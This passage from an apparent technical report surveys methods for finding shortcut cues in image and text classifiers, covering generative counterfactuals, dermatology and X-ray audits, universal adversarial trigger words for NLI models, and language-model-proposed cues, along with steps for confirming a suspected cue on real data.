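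Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used such a search to attack classifiers. They counted any image as a success if people recognised it and the classifier got it wrong, however far it was from every real image. Their generator was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to draw images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. It also took a label y, so they could ask it for a 3 or an 8. To make a classifier f give a wrong label t, the search minimised

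−log f(t | G(z, y)) + λ₁ · D(z, z₀) − λ₂ · log c(y | G(z, y)).

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. In the second, D measures how far z has moved beyond a small distance from a random starting point z₀, which keeps the search from finding the same image every time. The third term falls as c, a second classifier trained along with the generator, becomes more confident in the intended label. The λs set the weight of each term.

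Song and colleagues attacked two handwritten-digit classifiers with certificates guaranteeing that no perturbation of up to 0.1 could cause errors on more than 35.0% of the digits for one classifier, or 5.8% for the other. For each digit from 0 to 9, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong, and five people labelled each image. Most of the five saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The certificates were still correct, because they covered only small changes to existing images.

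These percentages also measure how often the generator met the label-preservation assumption, which here is that a generator asked for a 1 draws a 1. For that digit, people agreed with the requested label only 48.3% and 57.3% of the time. Searching for misclassified images probably lowers agreement further, because a badly drawn 1 is easy to misclassify.

The third term would cause a different problem in a search for shortcuts. Song and colleagues hypothesised that c would be relatively uncorrelated with the classifier under attack. But if both classifiers were trained on X-rays on which the hospital's lettering predicted the diagnosis, both might rely on the lettering. Changing it would then lower c's confidence in the intended label, so the search would avoid the cue the tester wanted to find.

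### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, can generate a much wider range of scenes. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) searched the images that Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, can produce. It used a version of denoising that adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the final image depends only on that noise and on the numbers that represent the text prompt. A program can then compute the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to both, by working back through every denoising step.

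In one experiment, they looked for images on which two classifiers, f and g, disagreed. The search began with the prompt "a photograph of" a class y and maximised

p_f(y | image) − p_g(y | image),

where each p is a classifier's probability for that class. For f they used CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name, and for g an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

The search found several kinds of picture that CLIP mislabelled. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It also labelled pictures of outer space as "space bar" when those words were written across them. CLIP seemed to be responding to parts of the class name instead of the object the whole name describes. Augustin and colleagues then looked up similar real photographs in a large public collection and found that CLIP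 made the same errors on them. This check was especially useful because Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so the generator and the classifier might have made some of the same errors.

A generative search can find cues that nobody suspected in advance, such as the wooden tables here. However, a search for disagreement between two classifiers misses any cue that both use. If both recognise mugs by the coffee inside, removing the coffee lowers both probabilities and hardly changes the difference between them.

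Augustin and colleagues also made counterfactuals of individual photographs, with a rule that the object should change and the background should stay the same. This makes the results easier to read, but it makes the search less likely to change any cue in the background. In the same work, they found that a part of one classifier associated with fiddler crabs responded to sand. The counterfactual search would be poorly suited to finding that cue, because the sand is part of the background.

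### Eyeliner and collarbones

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, audited classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Doctors already do some of these tasks, such as spotting cataracts. They don't normally do others, such as judging from a photograph of the eye whether a patient's haemoglobin is low. The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.97. The audit had four steps:

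1. Train a classifier, then freeze it so that nothing later in the audit changes it.
2. Train a generator called StylEx on the same images. It learns to redraw each image closely, and also to make the classifier give the redrawn image the same output as the original. The second requirement pushes it to keep details that matter to the classifier, even if they are hard to see.
3. Move the generator's coordinates up and down, one at a time, by four standard deviations on 1,000 images. Keep those that change the classifier's output by more than 0.15 on enough of the images (typically about 10%) and in a consistent direction.
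4. Show a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists what each remaining coordinate does to an image, and ask what has changed and why it might help the classifier.

The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Change that raised the predicted probability | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
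| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter blood vessels on the eye's surface | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounding with sex |
| Poor blood-sugar control | Paler eyelid margins | Possible new sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
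| Black race, from a chest X-ray | Lower collarbones | Possibly the direction of the X-ray |

The known signs served as positive controls, because there would be little reason to trust a new sign found by a method that missed the spokes of a cataract.

A targeted test would probably have missed eyeliner, since few people would think to check whether make-up affects a prediction of low haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its estimate that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suggested that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. They recommended dealing with this before considering such a model for use.

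The collarbone cue is harder to explain. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff usually take the X-ray at the bedside, from front to back, and the collarbones tend to appear higher. The panel suspected that the classifier was detecting this difference. Because Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays, and so expected higher collarbones to raise the predicted probability of Black race. Instead, higher collarbones lowered it. In this dataset, however, front-to-back images made up a smaller share of Black patients' X-rays (68.9%) than of White patients' (75.9%). Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google Research article about the study, report that this difference matches the direction of the cue.

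The explanation is therefore plausible, but the study recommends further investigation. Even if the explanation is right, the classifier must have used much more than the direction of the X-ray, perhaps including the more visible bones that the panel also noted. Based on the study's counts, direction alone would separate Black patients' images from the rest with an AUC of about 0.53, while the classifier scored 0.96.

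One cue made sense only to people who knew how the clinic worked. A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted probability of poor blood-sugar control. Both these rings and high blood sugar become more common with age, so doctors on the panel expected the opposite. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained therefore tended to be healthier, which could explain the result.

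The search didn't require anyone to guess a cue in advance, but Lang and colleagues made several choices that affected which cues they could report. Of the generator's 5,952 coordinates, they discarded the first 2,048 because these tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They set the cut-off for each classifier by hand so that about ten coordinates remained. Across the eight tasks, 42 passed the automatic filter, and the panel had time to review 15 in detail. An expert in each field had picked these 15, partly because they were easy to see and physiologically plausible. Experts also found some changes that they could see but couldn't describe. A cue that was odd, faint or hard to put into words could have been lost at any of these stages.

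### Dermatologists describe what changed

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who had audited the COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, later worked with two dermatologists to audit five classifiers that try to tell melanoma from harmless marks that resemble it (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). Two came from smartphone apps, two were academic models or copies of them, and one was modelled on the winner of a public competition. The researchers used 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 889 ordinary photographs. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and kind of image.

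Each generator made two versions of an image, one that its classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing them with each other instead of with the original reduces the risk of mistaking a side effect of the generator for a cue, because both have passed through the generator.

Two board-certified dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier had guided the changes. They examined pairs made from 192 images for each of the five classifiers. For the first 100 pairs, they described every difference in their own words. The researchers, who had not drawn up a list of cues in advance, grouped these descriptions into a standard list. The dermatologists used this list for the remaining pairs but could still add new terms.

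A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, appearing in more than half the pairs. This usually pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was on dermatoscope images with ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, which dermatologists look for.

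Brown spots, hair, grooves and a pink tint in the surrounding skin also influenced some of the classifiers, though the direction often varied. Dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of pairs, depending on the classifier. More hair usually went with a benign answer in dermatoscope images, but it could go with a malignant one in ordinary photographs. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the result in photographs, but not the usual result in dermatoscope images.

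DeGrave and colleagues checked the pink tint without a generator, by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula. DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, scored pinker images as more benign, and Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average shift was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence that the classifiers use the tint, which probably reflects lighting or camera settings. The researchers couldn't run the same check on most of the other cues, because there was no reliable way to add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

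### What a generator leaves out

Augustin and colleagues note that their search can find any problem "as long as the diffusion model can generate it". The same condition limits which of a model's possible cues any method in this section can find. For example, a generator can't change a hospital's lettering if its training images didn't include that lettering. Even when a detail is in the training images, the generator may not have learned it. DeGrave and colleagues began with an existing generator design that blurred fine details such as hair, and replaced it with one that kept them. They then found that hair influenced some of the classifiers, which the original design might well have hidden.

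A generator also favours changes that look natural, which helps keep the image recognisable but tends to preserve the usual combinations of cues. If one hospital's lettering nearly always appears with signs of disease, the generator is unlikely to produce a film with the lettering and healthy lungs. A tester needs such a film to find out whether the classifier is using the lettering or the lungs.

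The invented X-ray classifier from earlier in the report shows how this can affect a search. It gives a score of 5 to a diseased patient whose film carries the marker: 1 for pathology, 3 for the marker and 1 for texture. Suppose a second classifier doesn't use the marker but is otherwise the same, so it gives this patient a 2. The table shows what happens to both scores when we try to make the film look healthy with each of three generators.

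| Generator | What changes | Classifier that uses the marker | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a separate coordinate for the marker, and moves only that | Marker | 5 to −1 | 2 to 2 |
| Has learned one coordinate for "sick" | Pathology, marker and texture | 5 to −5 | 2 to −2 |
| Trained on films cropped to the lungs | Pathology and texture | 5 to 1 | 2 to −2 |

Only the first generator clearly reveals the shortcut. With the second, the lungs and the lettering change together, and both classifiers change their answer. The third can't alter the lettering, so the first classifier still reports disease when the lungs look healthy. This invariance failure is a clue, but a search for changed answers would miss it.

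In the dermatology audit, the generators changed lighting and skin tone together. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to darker skin or to darker lighting. They note that either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

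They did remove one cause of irrelevant changes. In the method they started from, the network that assesses realism compared each generated image with real images that had received the same classifier output. If most images classified as malignant included a ruler, this could lead the generator to add one even if rulers didn't affect the classifier's output. Their version compares generated images with real images regardless of classifier output. Each visible difference is therefore more likely to affect the classifier, but the method can't separate two features that the generator has learned to produce together.

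### When a request for one finding adds another

*RoentMod* (2026), by contrast, presents a chest X-ray editor that lets the user name the change. Given a real X-ray and a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", it redraws the X-ray with that finding added. Lauren Cooke and her co-authors built it by combining a diffusion model trained on X-rays with an existing image-editing method.

Two radiologists checked 800 edited films, 100 for each of eight findings. They judged 93% realistic, and for six of the findings the requested change was visible in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, from the rest of the study.

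However, the edits often added findings that the researchers hadn't requested. When the researchers asked for oedema (fluid in the lungs), the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films. This makes medical sense, since a failing heart is a common cause of oedema. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the films for each of the other requests, and oedema appeared in 46% of the films when the researchers asked only for an enlarged heart.

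The researchers then used the six remaining findings to test four existing models that look for many conditions at once. They added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how each model's predictions changed for all six. In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for others. In Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the typical prediction for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. ElixrB's predictions shifted most for pneumonia and oedema, by 58 to 75 points. The researchers concluded that the models use one illness as a shortcut for another, so that patients who look sicker overall get higher predictions for every finding.

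Some of these changes are not evidence of a shortcut. If a request for oedema also produces an enlarged heart, a model that reports an enlarged heart is correct. The results for this pair of findings therefore can't show that the model used oedema as a cue for heart size.

But unrequested findings are unlikely to explain all of the results. The researchers report median changes, so a clear rise means predictions went up in more than half of the films. If a second finding appeared in only 35% to 50% of the films, and predictions rose only in those films, the median would stay near zero. Adding oedema also changed the predictions for hernia, and the radiologists found few unrequested conditions that were medically unrelated to the requested one.

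The researchers offer two further pieces of evidence, one of which is a set of saliency maps. These showed that one of the models focused on the area of an added finding while predicting a different finding that had not been added. The maps support the researchers' conclusion only weakly, because in studies they cite, saliency maps stayed nearly the same after the model's weights were randomised.

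The other comes from training a new model on real X-rays together with edited ones, and comparing it with an existing model trained on real X-rays from the same source. On held-back real films, the AUC for oedema rose from 0.766 to 0.901. On films from a Spanish hospital, the AUC rose for five of the six findings, including hernia (from 0.784 to 0.898), and fell slightly for lung masses, from 0.841 to 0.833. Since the test films were real, flaws in the editor can't explain the gains. But the edited films also gave the new model more examples of each finding, made by a generator trained on another hospital's X-rays, so the gains may not come from removing shortcuts.

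The new model also tended to underpredict a finding when another was present. The researchers attribute this to having added only one finding to each film during editing, which suggests that training on counterfactuals can teach a model a new false correlation.

I think the study makes it likely that these models respond to general signs of illness, but it is much less convincing about any particular pair of findings, especially oedema and an enlarged heart. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may include changes too subtle for people to see. One of these might change a prediction, rather than the mass or fluid that a radiologist would point to. The same concern applies to the other audits, which is why the colour check in the dermatology study is so valuable.

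### Requirements for a counterfactual generator

*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) lists several requirements for a good counterfactual in medicine. It should be physiologically plausible, preserve legitimate correlations, stay close to the original, change few things, be feasible and reflect how the model behaves.

Some of these requirements conflict, such as making plausible edits and changing few things. An editor that adds an enlarged heart along with oedema makes a plausible edit, because the two often occur together in patients, but it changes more than it needs to. A doctor explaining a prediction to a patient may prefer the plausible edit, while someone looking for cues usually needs the sparse one, even if no real patient would have such an X-ray.

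Somebody also has to decide which correlations are legitimate and must be preserved, such as the link between oedema and an enlarged heart, and which are not, such as the link between a hospital's lettering and a diagnosis. A generator can't learn this distinction from the images alone, because both kinds of correlation appear in its training data.

Realism is easier to test. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly tell diffusion-generated retinal images from real ones. This shows that the images are believable, but an image with three changes can be just as believable as an image with one.

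How close an edited image is to the original depends on the measure used, as it did for norm balls. *RoentMod* compared its edited X-rays with real follow-up X-rays of patients who had since developed the same condition. The edited X-rays were closer to the originals than the follow-ups were on a measure based on the image network CLIP, but further away on one based on another network, InceptionV3.

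*RoentMod* describes two ways to stop a generator from changing one feature along with another. The RadEdit editor confines each change to an area that a person has drawn on the image. This would keep an edit to the lungs from altering the lettering, but somebody has to decide where a change may occur. The other approach uses structural causal models, which describe how each property of an image influences the others, so that a program can change one property and work out how the others should change. These models need an accurate description of how the data arose, including every confounder. A tester who could supply that for the COVID-19 X-rays would already have listed the hospital's lettering and could test it directly.

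## Searching in words: text inputs and cues proposed by language models

A search over images ends with a picture that somebody has to interpret, and the eye and skin audits needed panels of doctors to do it. If each step of the search is a word, a person can read the result directly.

### One word that changes the answer

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, ran such a search on models for natural language inference. These models read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. They decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The models had learned from SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. The researchers looked for a single word that, placed in front of every hypothesis, would push the model towards a chosen wrong label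 t:

minimise E[L(f(w ; x), t)] over all words w,

where w ; x is the input with the word added, and L and E are the loss and the average, as before.

A program can't nudge a word slightly, as it can a pixel. But a network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and this lets the program estimate the effect of replacing one word with another:

1. Put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch.
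2. Compute ∇L, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding e of the added word.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, estimate the change in loss as (e′ − e) · ∇L.
4. Try the most promising words on the batch, keep the best one, and repeat with new batches.

The search used two models, one of them ESIM. The researchers held back a third, DA-ELMo, to test whether the words would also work on a model the search hadn't used.

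| Correct label | Added word | ESIM accuracy | DA-ELMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.49% to 0.03% | 90.88% to 0.50% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.62% to 0.53% | 83.04% to 13.61% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.31% to 73.31% | 85.17% to 60.67% |

These words show how people wrote the dataset. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by how strongly each was associated with a label, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. Earlier work cited in *MINIMAL* (2021) found that a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label 67% of SNLI pairs correctly, although the task is meant to test how the two sentences relate.

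Someone with the data could have found these cues by counting. When Wallace and colleagues simply added words strongly associated with contradiction, such as "no" and "tv", one model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell below 3%. A search is more useful when the data are unavailable. *MINIMAL* generated its inputs from the model itself and still found a word that lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.3% to 0.06%.

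The label-preservation assumption is weaker here than it looks. A reader might take "nobody" at the start of a sentence as negating it, in which case "contradiction" isn't clearly wrong. "Championship" is better evidence of a shortcut, because it isn't a negation and still lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.83%.

The search had much less success with contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. Adding the same word to every hypothesis can't make each one more like its own premise, so that cue was outside the perturbation set.

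For a classifier of film reviews, they also banned words that express an opinion, since a word like "amazing" should change the answer. The search then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the search and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6%. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging lowered it nearly as far, to 11.3%, with "pointless sooooo lifeless". These words are legitimate cues, so without a list of such words to exclude, the search mostly confirmed that the classifier responds to opinions in a review.

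### Patterns written as code

A language model can propose cues that no single added word could express. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show a language model batches of training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns that recur but aren't needed for the task. Each proposal comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any example, so a program can count how often the pattern occurs with each label and recheck the association on separate data. For patterns that pass this check, another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's answer shifts.

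They tested two classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI. The method confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including negation and word overlap, which Wallace and colleagues' search could not find. It confirmed none for sentiment classifiers.

Researchers had published both the negation bias and the overlap bias by 2019, so the training data of a language model trained since then probably includes descriptions of them. Rediscovering these biases is a good check that the method works, but weak evidence that it can find a cue nobody suspected.

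### Refining a description until the classifier agrees

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, search for a description that produces a given answer from an image classifier. Unlike the diffusion-based search in the previous section, theirs needs no gradients, only the probabilities that the classifier reports, so an outsider could run it on a commercial service. To find out what makes a classifier answer "snorkel", it works like this:

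1. Start with the description "a picture of a random object" and have an image generator draw it.
2. Record the classifier's probability for "snorkel" and compare it with a running average of earlier values.
3. Turn the comparison into a written instruction. If the probability is rising but still very low, the instruction is to vary the subject and setting strongly.
4. Have one language model suggest an edit, based on the instruction and the best descriptions so far, and a second one apply it.
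5. Repeat up to 1,000 times, or until the classifier answers "snorkel" for ten pictures in a row.

The program also takes individual words from the successful descriptions, has the generator make an image from each one alone, and keeps the five that score highest. A round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full run for one class takes about four hours.

The search found several cues that nobody had to suggest in advance. ResNet-50 often answered "snorkel" for images of water, waves and sea animals that contained no snorkel. A vision transformer answered "space bar" for scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible, and "library" for classrooms and notice boards.

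The accuracy of the descriptions is harder to judge. Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the five words for each class were to the class's name. UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the transformer. CLIP-Dissect, which needs the classifier's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27. But if a classifier recognises snorkels by the water, an accurate description will get a low score. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which makes the measure a poor guide to how well the method finds shortcuts.

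Waterbirds is a better test because its makers planted a known cue, pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird. The search started from "a picture of a bird", and another model described the pictures that succeeded. The descriptions included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers then used these descriptions to sort the training images and retrain the classifier. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the researchers supplied the true combinations.

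### Ranking real photographs by a proposed cue

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, avoid generated pictures. They test vision-language models by asking whether an object, such as a fire hydrant, is in a photograph:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of fire hydrants, and filter the list with further questions.
2. Run an object detector on a collection of hydrant photographs, and rank them by its confidence that a given item, such as a road, is present.
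3. Show the tested model the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, and ask in three different wordings whether it sees a hydrant.
4. Compute the gap, P(yes | hydrant and road) − P(yes | hydrant, no road).
5. Do this for every item on the list and report the one with the largest gap.

The same steps on photographs without hydrants measure how much a cue makes the model report an object that isn't there.

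Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. LLaVA tended to report a bird when the image contained a bird feeder. The table gives average results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using the strongest cue for each object.

| Model | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it | Gap (points) | Largest gap from random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
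| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 20.4 | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 10.5 | – |

The last column matters because the largest of many gaps will usually be above zero even if none of the cues has any effect. To estimate how much of the result is due to chance, the researchers ranked the photographs at random 16 times and took the largest gap. Chance could produce about half of the gap on COCO, and nearly all of the gap for Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, a smaller collection (5.3 of 5.9 points). This baseline may be too low, because the list starts with 32 items and more than 16 may pass the filters.

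Ravuru and Srivastava object that SpurLens measures correlation, since it doesn't add or remove the cue. In photographs without a road, the hydrant might also be smaller or partly hidden. The test on photographs without the object avoids that problem, and GPT-4o-mini still reported absent objects in 11.2% of COCO photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without. But a street contains many things besides a road, and any of them could explain the difference.

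### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

A tester can also search by selection, writing many questions and keeping those that some model fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test for current models this way, using easy-looking questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout, and kept those that some model in a slightly larger panel also failed. Finally, they dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could answer, and any that was ambiguous or otherwise faulty. This left 136 families of four questions each.

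| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The 16 tries consist of four tries at each of the four questions. Some of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 tries. If every try failed independently at the same rate, the five best models would average about 60% on the stricter measure. They average 85.8%, so their errors are concentrated in particular questions.

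A tester might look for cues in those questions. Failing one question only weakly predicts failing its variants, and most of the families that the stronger models fail have just one troublesome question, so something about that question's wording or picture seems to matter. But variants can differ in several ways at once, and some have different correct answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cue. About half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model gets right on some tries and wrong on others. The input is identical each time, so a cue in the input can't be the whole explanation.

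Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by apparent cause. It attributed 73% to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the tested model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This invariance failure suggests that the model uses the riddle's well-known wording as a shortcut, which a tester could check.

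Which questions are selected depends on the models used to select them. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final comparison were released after the questions had been written, so the test would cover a weakness unique to newer models only by chance.

### Who has to think of the cue

The one-word search tried the whole vocabulary, so nobody had to think of "championship". When a language model proposes the cues, the search can test only those the model names. Image captions can suggest some of them. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses a language model to turn automatically written captions into possible associations, but these captions can mention only what the captioning system can name.

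Howler monkeys are an example of how this can fail. Many ImageNet pictures of them contain dense foliage with subtle combinations of texture and shape. Carnemolla and colleagues report that their search went back and forth on this class without settling, because such cues are hard to put into words. When Hosseini and colleagues asked three language models what appears with howler monkeys, all three listed trees, leaves and vines, but "leaf" doesn't describe a texture. All three also listed sunlight, which SpurLens's filters are designed to remove because a detector can't locate it in a picture. The same filters would probably remove the contrast and sharpness that revealed the source of the COVID-19 X-rays.

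A language model can suggest a wider range of cues than one expert. SpurLens could start from 32 suggestions for each of 79 kinds of COCO object, which few people would have the patience to write. But SpurLens prompts the model for things that commonly appear with an object, so the suggestions draw on general knowledge. In the eye audit, only people who knew how the screening programme worked could make sense of the pale ring around the cornea, and a language model would lack that information unless somebody had supplied it.

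Experts can also misjudge which questions a model will get wrong. Kelly and colleagues chose questions of 19 kinds to make models fail, but found that human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across those kinds (−0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it much easier to count objects, which the models often got wrong.

A proposer trained on much the same data as the tested model might overlook the same things. Hosseini and colleagues compared GPT-4's suggestions for COCO objects with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5. About 42% of the other models' suggestions had a near-identical match on GPT-4's list, and about 62% had at least a closely related one. They conclude that the choice of proposer makes little difference. This overlap also makes a second language model a less independent source of ideas than it seems, though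 the roughly 38% of suggestions without a close match would still widen the search.

Similar training may even help the proposer find some cues. GPT-4 proposed the cues for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, and this pairing produced the largest gap on COCO. The proposer can suggest "road" if it has learned that roads and hydrants go together, and it can learn this association from the same data that led the other model to use the shortcut. The proposer is more likely to miss cues that people rarely write about, such as the traces of a particular scanner.

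Comparing models with each other has a related weakness, because it misses any mistake that all the models share. This applies to *VISTA* (2026), which flags a vision-language model when its answers are consistent across tries but differ from those of its peers, and to the earlier search for images that two classifiers label differently. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though the models came from three companies. Comparing peers on that variant would make the three models that passed look like outliers.

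## From a found change to a confirmed cue

A successful perturbation search shows that a particular change to a particular input altered the model's answer. The claim that the model uses a cue is broader. If a classifier uses the lettering on X-rays, its answers should also depend on the lettering on X-rays that the search did not change.

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that the output of methods for explaining AI models can contribute to scientific explanation only if researchers make it testable. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris (2025) treats an explanation as a conjecture that should be open to criticism and hard to vary. A description of a cue that a tester can stretch to fit any result meets neither paper's requirements.

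### Five steps, and how a description can fail at each

The steps below combine checks that several research groups have used separately. Suppose a search has flipped many answers of an X-ray classifier.

1. Collect many changes. Run the search on hundreds of films, from several starting points each, and hold some films back. If a change works only on the film for which the search found it, there is no general cue to describe.
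2. Group the changes that look alike, then rerun the search with new random starting points. A group that doesn't reappear was probably an accident of the first run.
3. Ask several people, working separately, to describe what the changes in each group have in common. Mix in control pairs whose changes left the answer alone. The description is in trouble if people disagree, or if they describe the controls in the same way.
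4. Write down what the description predicts for new films, including the direction of the effect. If the cue is the lettering, healthy patients whose films carry the letter should get higher scores than healthy patients whose films don't. Look also for a rival description that fits the same changes, and for a film on which the two disagree. A description that rules nothing out has failed already.
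5. Test the prediction on real, unedited films, gathered without the search or the generator. The description is wrong if the scores don't differ as predicted, or if they differ just as much when the tester sorts the films by something irrelevant.

The last step matters because edited images can mislead. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) used grey boxes to cover the people in photographs of tennis rackets, and a classifier changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time. The boxes themselves might have caused some of these changes, so the researchers also compared unedited photographs with and without people.

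Editing an image can substantially change how often a model reports an absent object. After objects were deleted from COCO photographs, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL still reported them in 35.3% of the pictures containing the strongest cue, compared with 13.5% of unedited photographs that had the cue but not the object. Hosseini and colleagues, who ran this test, suggest that the models handle unusual inputs like the edited photographs poorly. Deleting an object can also leave a hole in the object's shape.

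### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Two large studies carried out most of these steps on ImageNet. Both started from features inside an adversarially trained classifier instead of collecting perturbations one image at a time.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used a network that computes 2,048 numbers for each image just before its output. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The researchers regrouped the sum into components, each capturing one way in which the training images of that class differ from each other:

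score for class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + a constant,

where each α is one component's contribution for image x. To see what a component responds to, they ran a norm-ball search from a plain grey image. It allowed an ℓ2 change of up to 30 and maximised the component instead of the loss. For one hummingbird component, the result looked like a bird feeder with no bird.

For each class, they took the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose pictures the classifier assigned to the class with the most confidence. A machine-learning researcher examined each picture beside the five training photographs with the highest values for that component, with heat maps showing where the component responded. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something that wasn't part of the class, the photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps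 mostly missed the class object. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

If the cue is a bird feeder, the classifier should label a feeder without a bird "hummingbird". To test this, the researchers ranked nine million photographs from a separate public collection by their value on the component, and looked for pictures that contained the cue but not the class object. They added results from a text search for hummingbird feeders. The robust classifier and three ordinary ones all labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". The classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" even to two feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

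Photographs like these show whether the classifier needs the object. If it answers "hummingbird" for a picture of a feeder alone, the bird can't explain the answer, as it might in a picture of both. The tester doesn't have to assume that a change preserved the correct label, because people can see that there is no hummingbird. The photograph is also unedited, so a mask or a generator can't have caused the error. *Corner Cases* (2025) uses a quicker version of the test, painting the object out and checking whether the classifier still names it, but then the editing itself may affect the answer.

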